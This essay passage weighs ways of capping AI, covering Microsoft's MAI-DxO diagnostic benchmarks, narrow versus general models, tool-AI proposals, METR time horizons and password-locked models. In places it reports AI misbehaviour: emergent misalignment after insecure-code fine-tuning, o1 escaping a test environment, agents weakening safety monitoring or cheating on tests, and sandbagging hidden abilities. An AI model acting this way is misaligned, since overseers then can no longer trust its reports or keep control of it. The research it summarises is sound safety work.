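A system that outperformed every doctor but could do nothing else would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Taken literally, the plan therefore limits how broad a system may be but not how good. But alongside medicine and clean energy, Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, which is about as general as a product can be. Microsoft also offers a general reasoning model and a coding model, both listed on the site that carries Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025)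 took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to artificial general intelligence. Medicine is therefore the fairest test of whether a system's scope can stay narrow.

### How MAI-DxO works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish those diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. After a debate, the panel questions the patient, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

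The revisions follow Bayes' rule, at least in spirit. Suppose the panel gives three diseases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a test is positive in 90% of patients with the first disease but only 10% of patients with either of the others. After a positive result, the probability of the first disease is

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.9.

A test that came back positive equally often in all three diseases would not change the list, so the panel should not pay for it.

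Decades ago, researchers built narrow, expert-level systems on this principle for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. But specialists had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases, and this work held back the systems' adoption. A language model has already learned much of that knowledge from its training text, so Microsoft did not have to collect it or train a model. MAI-DxO is a scaffold around an existing model. Nori and colleagues developed it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then ran it on models from several other companies. According to Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, MAI-DxO "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians".

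### The comparison with physicians

To test the system, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player sees two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player requests it. If the player orders a test that isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis out of five, and four or more counts as correct. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic, but judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

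Twenty-one general physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases. They could not use search engines or other online references. They averaged 19.9% correct, and the best reached 41%. (Suleyman writes in his essay that doctors "max out at about 20%", but that was their average.) MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3, reached 81.9% on the full set in its standard form, and 85.5% when several panels ran in parallel and another chose between their answers.

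A second study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, made the comparison fairer by letting some doctors use reference materials. Those with references got 36% of the hard cases right, compared with 22% for doctors without them and about 83% for MAI-DxO, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The study also included 325 emergency department cases that were more typical, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

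The physicians were still at a disadvantage, because in a hospital a generalist with a baffling patient would call a specialist, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation could not establish whether patients would be healthier. The original 304 cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients who consent will receive normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

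### Where the medical ability comes from

For a regulator interested in task scope, the more important comparison is between MAI-DxO and the same models without it. The o3 figures below come from Nori and colleagues, and the others come from *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the *Science* study.

| General-purpose model | Hard cases solved with a simple prompt | Hard cases solved with MAI-DxO |
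|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

With only a simple prompt, GPT-5 beat the physicians who had references by about 43 points. The MAI-DxO orchestrator added about four more, so roughly nine-tenths of the system's lead came from OpenAI's general-purpose model. The orchestrator made little difference on the emergency cases, but it cut the estimated cost of diagnosing hard cases with GPT-5 from about $8,400 to about $5,400 per case.

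Oddly, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 with a simple prompt but better inside MAI-DxO, so an inspector who used only the simple prompt would have concluded that the newer model was worse at diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had suggested that under simple prompts, models default to behavior learned in training for general use, and that MAI-DxO's panel may override it.

Brodeur and colleagues had already found in *Science*, earlier in 2026, that a general-purpose model could outperform physicians without an elaborate scaffold. They tested o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model, on 143 of the journal's hard cases. It included the correct diagnosis in its list of candidates 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. On emergency cases, o1 was right or nearly right 67% of the time and physicians 55%, as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors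 in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports. The study found a larger gap on decisions about managing patients, where o1 scored 89% and physicians 34%, but this result deserves less weight. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the marking scheme gave points for each of 22 items and deducted none for wrong or unnecessary tests, which favours long lists. Microsoft's benchmark is less open to this objection, because it allows only one final diagnosis and counts the cost of every test.

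### Narrow products and narrow models

MAI-DxO is a narrow product whose software directs the model to ask questions, order tests and name a disease. But GPT-5 can also write software, plan a marketing campaign or explain tax law, and anyone with access can use those abilities by leaving out Microsoft's prompts. In the diamond thief comparison, such a product is more like the law-abiding adult or the prisoner than the infant who cannot walk.

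AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built to play board games, is a narrow model. Silver and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2018. Its chess network takes in a board position as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves and a forecast of the result. It learned entirely by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match. It can't be prompted to diagnose a patient, because it has no way to receive the question or write the answer. The training method was more general than the model, since DeepMind also used it for Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

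DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, related sequences and known structures. In a 2020 contest, its typical error was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

| | AlphaZero for chess | AlphaFold 2 | GPT-5 in MAI-DxO |
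|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Board positions | Protein sequences and structures | Text on any subject |
| Puts out | Moves and a forecast | Positions of atoms | Text on any subject |
| Learned from | Games against itself | Protein data | Varied text, then further training |
| Without the product's software | Plays chess | Predicts structures | Works as a general assistant |

Two inspectors could agree on the first two rows without testing the model, so this specifies narrowness better than counting tasks does. The European Commission similarly asks whether a model can generate language. The test is also fairly robust. Researchers have adapted AlphaFold to neighbouring problems in protein science, but making it converse would require replacing its inputs and outputs and training it on text, which amounts to building a new model. Narrowness protects better against loss of control than against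 misuse, such as designing toxins.

Narrow models can do a good deal of useful work. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute, and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers checked. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules to predict which would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and used it to identify halicin, a promising antibiotic. So a regulator who wants AI to find drug candidates can get some of them without a general-purpose model. In both cases the developers could state the problem in a fixed form, and had plenty of examples or a reliable way to score answers.

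Conversations with patients have no fixed form. People describe their symptoms in their own words, and the fact that settles the diagnosis may lie outside medicine. In one of the journal's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO raised the possibility of exposure to a toxin on the ward and asked about it, while o3 without MAI-DxO ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. Anticipating that a patient might drink sanitiser takes some knowledge of how people behave, which a system restricted to textbook medicine might lack.

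### Why predicting text produces general ability

Developers do not have to teach a language model each of these skills separately. The loss that pretraining reduces is an average over everything in the training text:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Here L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses on different kinds of text, such as case reports, recipes and computer code, and each w is that kind's share of the tokens. Training lowers L by improving the model's predictions on any of these kinds of text. Knowing medicine helps a model predict the last line of a case report, and being able to add helps it predict what follows "48 + 37 =". Training on varied text therefore pushes a model to learn many tasks that nobody listed.

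GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, made it widely known that a language model can do tasks it was not specifically trained for. Its developers trained the 175-billion-parameter model only to predict the next token. When Brown and colleagues gave it a few examples of a task in the prompt, it could translate, answer trivia questions, and add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these three-digit problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit problems only about half the time, so the ability grew with scale even though the training goal stayed the same.

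A developer could try to avoid this by training only on medical text. The model would be less general, but medical writing also contains statistics, chemistry, law and a lot of ordinary reasoning, and the developer would give up whatever the model could learn from other text. The evidence so far favours general models. In a 2023 study by Microsoft researchers, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, with careful prompting and no medical fine-tuning. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general-purpose model adapted for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

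### Whether one skill improves others

Training a general model further on one subject may also improve it at others. If it does, a rule that allowed developers to train only on mathematics could still let them build a better all-rounder. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that were good at mathematics. They measured how far the improvement carried over with a Transferability Index, which in essence is

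index = (relative gain in another area ÷ relative gain in mathematics) × 100%.

Suppose further training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its coding score from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%. The index for coding is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. If its score for following instructions falls from 80 to 72, a loss of 10%, the index for following instructions is −20%.

Some of the models also improved in other areas, and others did not. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning tended to improve the model in other areas too, while fine-tuning it to imitate worked solutions often weakened its general abilities. An inspector who knew only that the training data were mathematical could not have predicted which would happen. The leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement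 learning for mathematics and code, so their models probably gain some general ability from it, although a result for one fairly small model may not hold for much larger ones.

The researchers did not choose which abilities the model lost through imitation, so a developer who used imitation to make a model narrow could find that it had become worse at following instructions but was still good at hacking.

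### Narrow training with broad effects on behaviour

Specialising a model can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide such flaws from a user.

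This effect is especially relevant to medical developers because Turner and colleagues (2025) also produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. However, their examples were deliberately harmful, and hospital records with occasional mistakes are a much milder case.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to contain the effect by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no run that learned the task equally well and left the model better behaved on other questions. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. Some answers suffered more than others, and the model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which ones.

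These experiments undermine the assumption that specialising a general-purpose model changes only how it handles that specialty. They concern behaviour, however, and nobody showed that the models became more capable of anything dangerous.

### Medicine under a ceiling

Suleyman could fairly reply that a narrow product is still safer than an unrestricted agent. A system that can only question patients and order tests has few opportunities to do harm, and a hospital can watch what it does. But these limits on access and behaviour don't keep the underlying model below superintelligence. Narrow products may even increase demand for stronger general-purpose models. As Сизов notes, the gap between weak and strong models in the *Science* study was larger than the improvement from MAI-DxO, so a company that wants a better diagnostic product has good reason to want a better general model.

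The same results suggest that medicine would lose fairly little from a ceiling on general-purpose models. In the same standard set-up, o3 solved 81.9% of the hard cases and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year later, solved almost 87%. Had governments stopped general-purpose models at o3's level, doctors would have had a model about five percentage points less accurate on this test. The gap may be small partly because scores are nearing the test's maximum. Diagnosis is also only one part of medicine, and five points might matter a lot to patients. Still, o3 provided most of the measured benefit and was well short of superintelligence.

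Microsoft's next medical system may be closer to a narrow model, depending on how it is built. Suleyman said the company is training a foundation model for health care with the Mayo Clinic, for release in 2027, and he hopes to predict how a patient's medical record will develop. A model that learned only from coded records, such as test results and prescriptions, and could generate only such records would be narrow like AlphaFold. One that also read and wrote doctors' notes would be another language model, and one that started from a general-purpose model would inherit its other abilities. Microsoft seems to be aiming for a broader system, since it defines medical superintelligence as outperforming the best human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. A system that could coordinate a hospital would need to plan, negotiate and manage a budget as well as practise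 medicine.

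## Tool AI: limiting autonomy instead of intelligence

Microsoft's plan would limit how many fields a system masters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would allow a system to be both broad and expert, as long as it leaves actions to people. He thinks the worst dangers come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can probably manage systems that lack at least one of these. If a general-purpose model already matches experts, autonomy is the only one of the three left to limit.

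### Aguirre's three-part test

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | it can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | it has a wide scope, does tasks nobody trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
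| Intelligence | it matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The word "easily" is as vague here as in the American bill to ban superintelligence. Inspectors could also disagree about whether a system is general. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and video games, as general, whereas the European Commission treats playing games as narrow.

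A developer's duties would grow with the number of properties. A system strong in none of them would face no requirements, and a system strong in one might need a safety case before release, depending on its use. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register before training and pass independent audits before release. A system strong in all three would need official approval before training. To release it, the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in a kill switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre wants the guarantee to include a numerical limit and a justification for it, as in aviation. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide that justification. Nobody can produce such proofs for a large neural network today, so in practice the rule would be close to a ban.

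Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would also change the law on liability. If a system were strong in all three properties, its developer and everyone else responsible for it would be jointly liable for any harm it caused, without proof of fault. Executives who were grossly negligent would be personally liable. The ordinary rules would apply if the developer showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used less than about a tenth of the compute that Aguirre would allow.

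### Caps on training and running speed

Aguirre would prohibit any model that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, ten times California's threshold. No model had used that much when he wrote in March 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cap would have allowed them.

Aguirre's method of counting is stricter than California's, however. It includes every computation that could have affected the model, even the training of any larger model it learned from. In the earlier example, a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ to distill it into a smaller one. Under his rule, the smaller model's total would be 3.2 × 10²⁶.

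The other cap limits a running system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ per second to keep up with human thought, so one system under the cap could contain

10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 33,000

copies of GPT-4, all working at that speed. In an hour they would get through about 16 working years of thought, far more than a supervisor could read. For a system that reasons at length, the cap is much tighter. By Aguirre's estimate, o3 would need roughly the whole 10²⁰ to solve ARC-AGI puzzles as fast as a person.

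Aguirre calls compute limits "a somewhat blunt tool" and doubts that they would prevent dangerous general AI unless they were quite low. He would let an international agency lower the limits as algorithms improved. With the limits at their starting levels, the three-part test would have to provide most of the protection.

### Services and scientists

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a more modular kind of tool in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a bounded job with bounded resources. To find a drug, one service might search the literature, another might propose molecules and a third might predict which are toxic, while chemists decided what to make. Services could also help engineers build better services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting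 itself. Aguirre borrows this idea. In his version, some components might be black boxes, but people could follow what passed between them, and only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable.

Something has to connect the services, though, and software that chooses the next service, checks the result and tries again is close to being an agent. Drexler does not dismiss this worry. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as later saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Developers also tend to build today's multi-part systems from copies of one general-purpose model, as Microsoft did with the five doctors in MAI-DxO, so the parts have separate roles but the same broad abilities.

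Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, would remove goals from the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but does not try to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories according to how probable each one is:

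P(harm) = P(theory 1) × P(harm if theory 1 is true) + P(theory 2) × P(harm if theory 2 is true) + …

Suppose an ordinary AI agent issues a command to wipe a disk. The Scientist AI assigns an 80% probability to the theory that the disk is unused, in which case wiping it has a 1% chance of doing harm. It assigns 20% to the theory that the disk holds the only backup, in which case the chance of harm is 90%. The overall probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 19%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the command. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 1% and might allow the command. Bengio and colleagues also want a Scientist AI to speed up research, for example by suggesting which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. People would then carry out the experiment.

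A system that predicts well could still supply plans. If someone asks what a skilled hacker would type next, an accurate answer is a step in an attack. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat human writing as evidence to explain, rather than learn to imitate it as an ordinary language model does. That might keep the system from acquiring goals of its own, but it would not stop a user from acting on its answers.

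### Whether agents earn more

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016, argues that people will abandon tools for agents even if tools are safer. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had offered Google Maps as a model of safe AI. A tool calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent takes the route itself. Branwen argues that users will prefer the agent because they want to reach their destination, and directions still leave them to make the trip themselves.

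Human supervision also costs time. If people's checks take up a share h of a job, and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, and a person spends ten of those hours checking the intermediate steps. If AI does the other 30 hours' work in two, the job takes 12 hours and is done 3.3 times as fast. If the person instead spends one hour checking only the finished result, the job takes three hours and is done 13 times as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by dropping the intermediate checks.

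Supervisors can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen says, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

Since then, the market has mostly developed as Branwen expected. The leading companies sell general-purpose models that can act, not the narrow tools that Drexler thought would win economically. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to ordinary commercial reasons, chiefly that users want agents.

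But people are still needed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the pressure to remove people is probably strongest where a computer can check the result, as in much of programming, and weaker where the work depends on judgment. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change. A company that limited autonomy voluntarily would still be at a disadvantage in programming, so the limit would have to apply to its competitors too.

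### Whether agents learn better

Branwen also claims that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemical is toxic above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a model has to find that dose to the nearest milligram. It needs something like a thousand results if the doses are chosen at random, but only ten if it can choose each dose itself, because each test can then halve the remaining range (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

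One of Branwen's main examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions people had never tried. Branwen also argues more generally that, with enough training, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering.

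Reasoning models support this. OpenAI's o1 learned from much more trial and error than GPT-4o, and scored well above it on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index despite having the same pretraining loss. But the advantage depends on feedback. Newsroom America notes that RL has driven gains in mathematics and coding but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast became the best in their fields by learning from fixed datasets instead. And if Pachocki is right that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, then most of it comes from predicting text that the model did not choose.

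Branwen also uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem, as well as sending an email or moving a robot's arm. A limit on autonomy could allow every choice that stays inside the computation. A developer could also train a model by RL in a closed simulation and then sell it only as an adviser, keeping much of the gain in intelligence.

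The drawback is that the adviser would have learned how to pursue goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and gives the example of o1 breaking out of a test environment to fix a broken test. Even training on text alone may cause some of this behavior. Branwen thought the problem was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents.

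### How a scaffold turns an adviser into an agent

Imagine that a small company uses a language model only to answer questions. An accountant pastes in a list of invoices, asks which are overdue, and copies the model's suggested reminders into emails. A programmer then writes a short program that does the following:

1. It sends the model a goal (collect the overdue invoices), a list of permitted commands, such as reading the accounts or sending an email, and a record of what has happened so far.
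2. It asks the model to write the next command.
3. It runs that command and adds the result to the record.
4. It repeats these steps until the model replies that the job is finished.

The model still takes in and produces text, and its weights have not changed. But now when it writes a command to send customer 12 a reminder, the customer gets an email. If the customer replies to dispute the bill, the model can look up the order and answer. The programmer might at first have the accountant approve every message, but could remove that check in a few seconds.

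An inspector who examined only the weights could not tell the adviser from the agent. Aguirre anticipates this by defining a passive system as one with very little ability to act "even under modest modification". But that definition excludes almost any language model that plans well, including one sold only as an adviser. Aguirre could plausibly say in 2025 that GPT-4 was not strongly autonomous, because it was bad at long tasks. That was a limit on its ability, and later models have largely overcome it.

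Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A model that plans badly would also give poor advice on experiments or software projects. An oracle that can plan but declines to would be limited only in its behaviour, and a user might get round that limit by rephrasing the question.

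### METR's time horizon

A regulator might hope to measure how long a model can work without help. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and their successful times set each task's length. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI agents, each a model plus a scaffold, and fitted a curve of roughly this form to the results:

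probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long a task takes a person and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter, so the model could do ten-minute tasks fairly reliably. The curve is symmetrical, so the model should also have completed about one in five tasks that took people four hours.

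| Model | 50% horizon | When METR published it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | March 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | November 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and projected that agents would manage a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, agents would manage a month of work by the middle of 2027.

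The tests have had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but they add in the post's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

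Even a precise horizon would be the wrong measure for a limit on autonomy. METR explains that the horizon reflects how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Under close supervision, an agent might take two hours to finish a task that takes a person 16, while a simple trading bot could run unsupervised for years without being able to do any of METR's tasks. The horizon also depends on whose working times are used. On some of METR's software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If a law set the limit at eight hours, a problem that took a maintainer one hour could fall on either side of it, depending on who was timed.

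Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Performance in real jobs may differ even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's horizon with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

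### Scales of autonomy and direct limits

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An accountant who asks a program to draft emails and then sends them is an operator. If the program works alone and asks only before sending an email, the accountant is an approver. If it sends emails without asking, the accountant is an observer. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the system is.

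Two inspectors could probably agree on a product's level of autonomy by watching it in use. But an approver who clicks "yes" 500 times a day is hardly supervising anything. Branwen sees signs of this in the American drone programme, where workload was turning human control into a formality.

A regulator could also limit what the scaffold allows. The invoice agent might be allowed to read the accounts but not change them, and have to stop after 30 minutes or $5 of computing. An inspector can check such limits in the program and its logs. The limits hold even if the model tries to exceed them, provided it cannot break out of the program.

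Limits on session length restrict the amount of work less well. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 30-minute session covers two and a half hours of human work, and the next session can start from notes left by the previous one. A thousand agents that each obeyed the limit could together do 2,500 hours of human work. The limit would therefore have to apply to the whole group, as Aguirre's cap on running speed does by counting connected systems together. Even then, anyone with an open-weight model could write a scaffold without limits.

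### Microsoft's code of conduct

Microsoft has drafted limits on its models' behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

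Such a code would leave the model as capable as before, like the robber in the diamond example who chooses not to steal. One advantage over permissions and spending limits is that a trained disposition stays with the weights when someone writes a new scaffold. But fine-tuning can remove it, and a model may apply it badly in situations its training did not cover. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had exceeded their authority by treating routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

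The rule about failing a task also conflicts with the usual way of training agents, which rewards them for finishing. A developer would have to detect when an agent succeeded by breaking a rule and withhold the reward. METR already faces this detection problem in its time-horizon tests, where an agent can score well by cheating. It uses software and people to search the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers check each suspicious run.

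## Password-locked models: can testing show that an ability is absent?

Aguirre's three-part test, the American bill's list of forbidden traits and the measures that Anthropic prefers to perplexity all require someone to find out what a model can do. A regulator enforcing a ceiling needs to know what the model cannot do, but tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

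*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to translate like a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. To prove that a model does not possess an ability, an inspector would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

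Fine-tuning might find abilities that prompts miss, but it is hard to check how well it works because researchers know of few models with naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made models with abilities hidden on purpose.

### Hiding an ability and getting it back

For the coding experiment, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to write good code when the prompt contained the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They trained it to imitate the bad code of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when the password was missing. Many of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would not treat just any odd sentence as the password. The researchers also locked models' abilities in mathematics, in explaining mistakes in code, and in answering multiple-choice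 exam questions.

Such a model looks incompetent to someone without the password. The researchers knew its true ability, so they could measure how much of it each method recovered.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

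Unlocking the models might have been easy only because the researchers had added the lock by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. To check, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but it still worked.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for cases where an inspector can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. The model recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and hardly ever got anything right. If a locked model answers one problem in ten correctly, each round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training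 set. If it answers only one in a thousand correctly, a typical round yields one correct answer or none, and the model trains almost entirely on its own mistakes.

Weak demonstrations were also a problem. Training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, made them better than Llama but often left them far below their real level, however many answers the researchers used. When the task was to explain mistakes, even good reference answers did not make the model perform as well as it did with the password, probably because it had learned by RL to write better explanations than the references. This is a problem for a ceiling just short of superintelligence, because the abilities that matter most there are ones that no person has, so nobody could write a good demonstration of them.

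Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in real models may be harder to find. They had recently trained their models on the locked skill, which probably made it easier to recover. A real model might also never produce an answer worth rewarding, or it could underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock by adapting circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity a model needs to produce an answer. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. They recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and found signs that combining methods helps.

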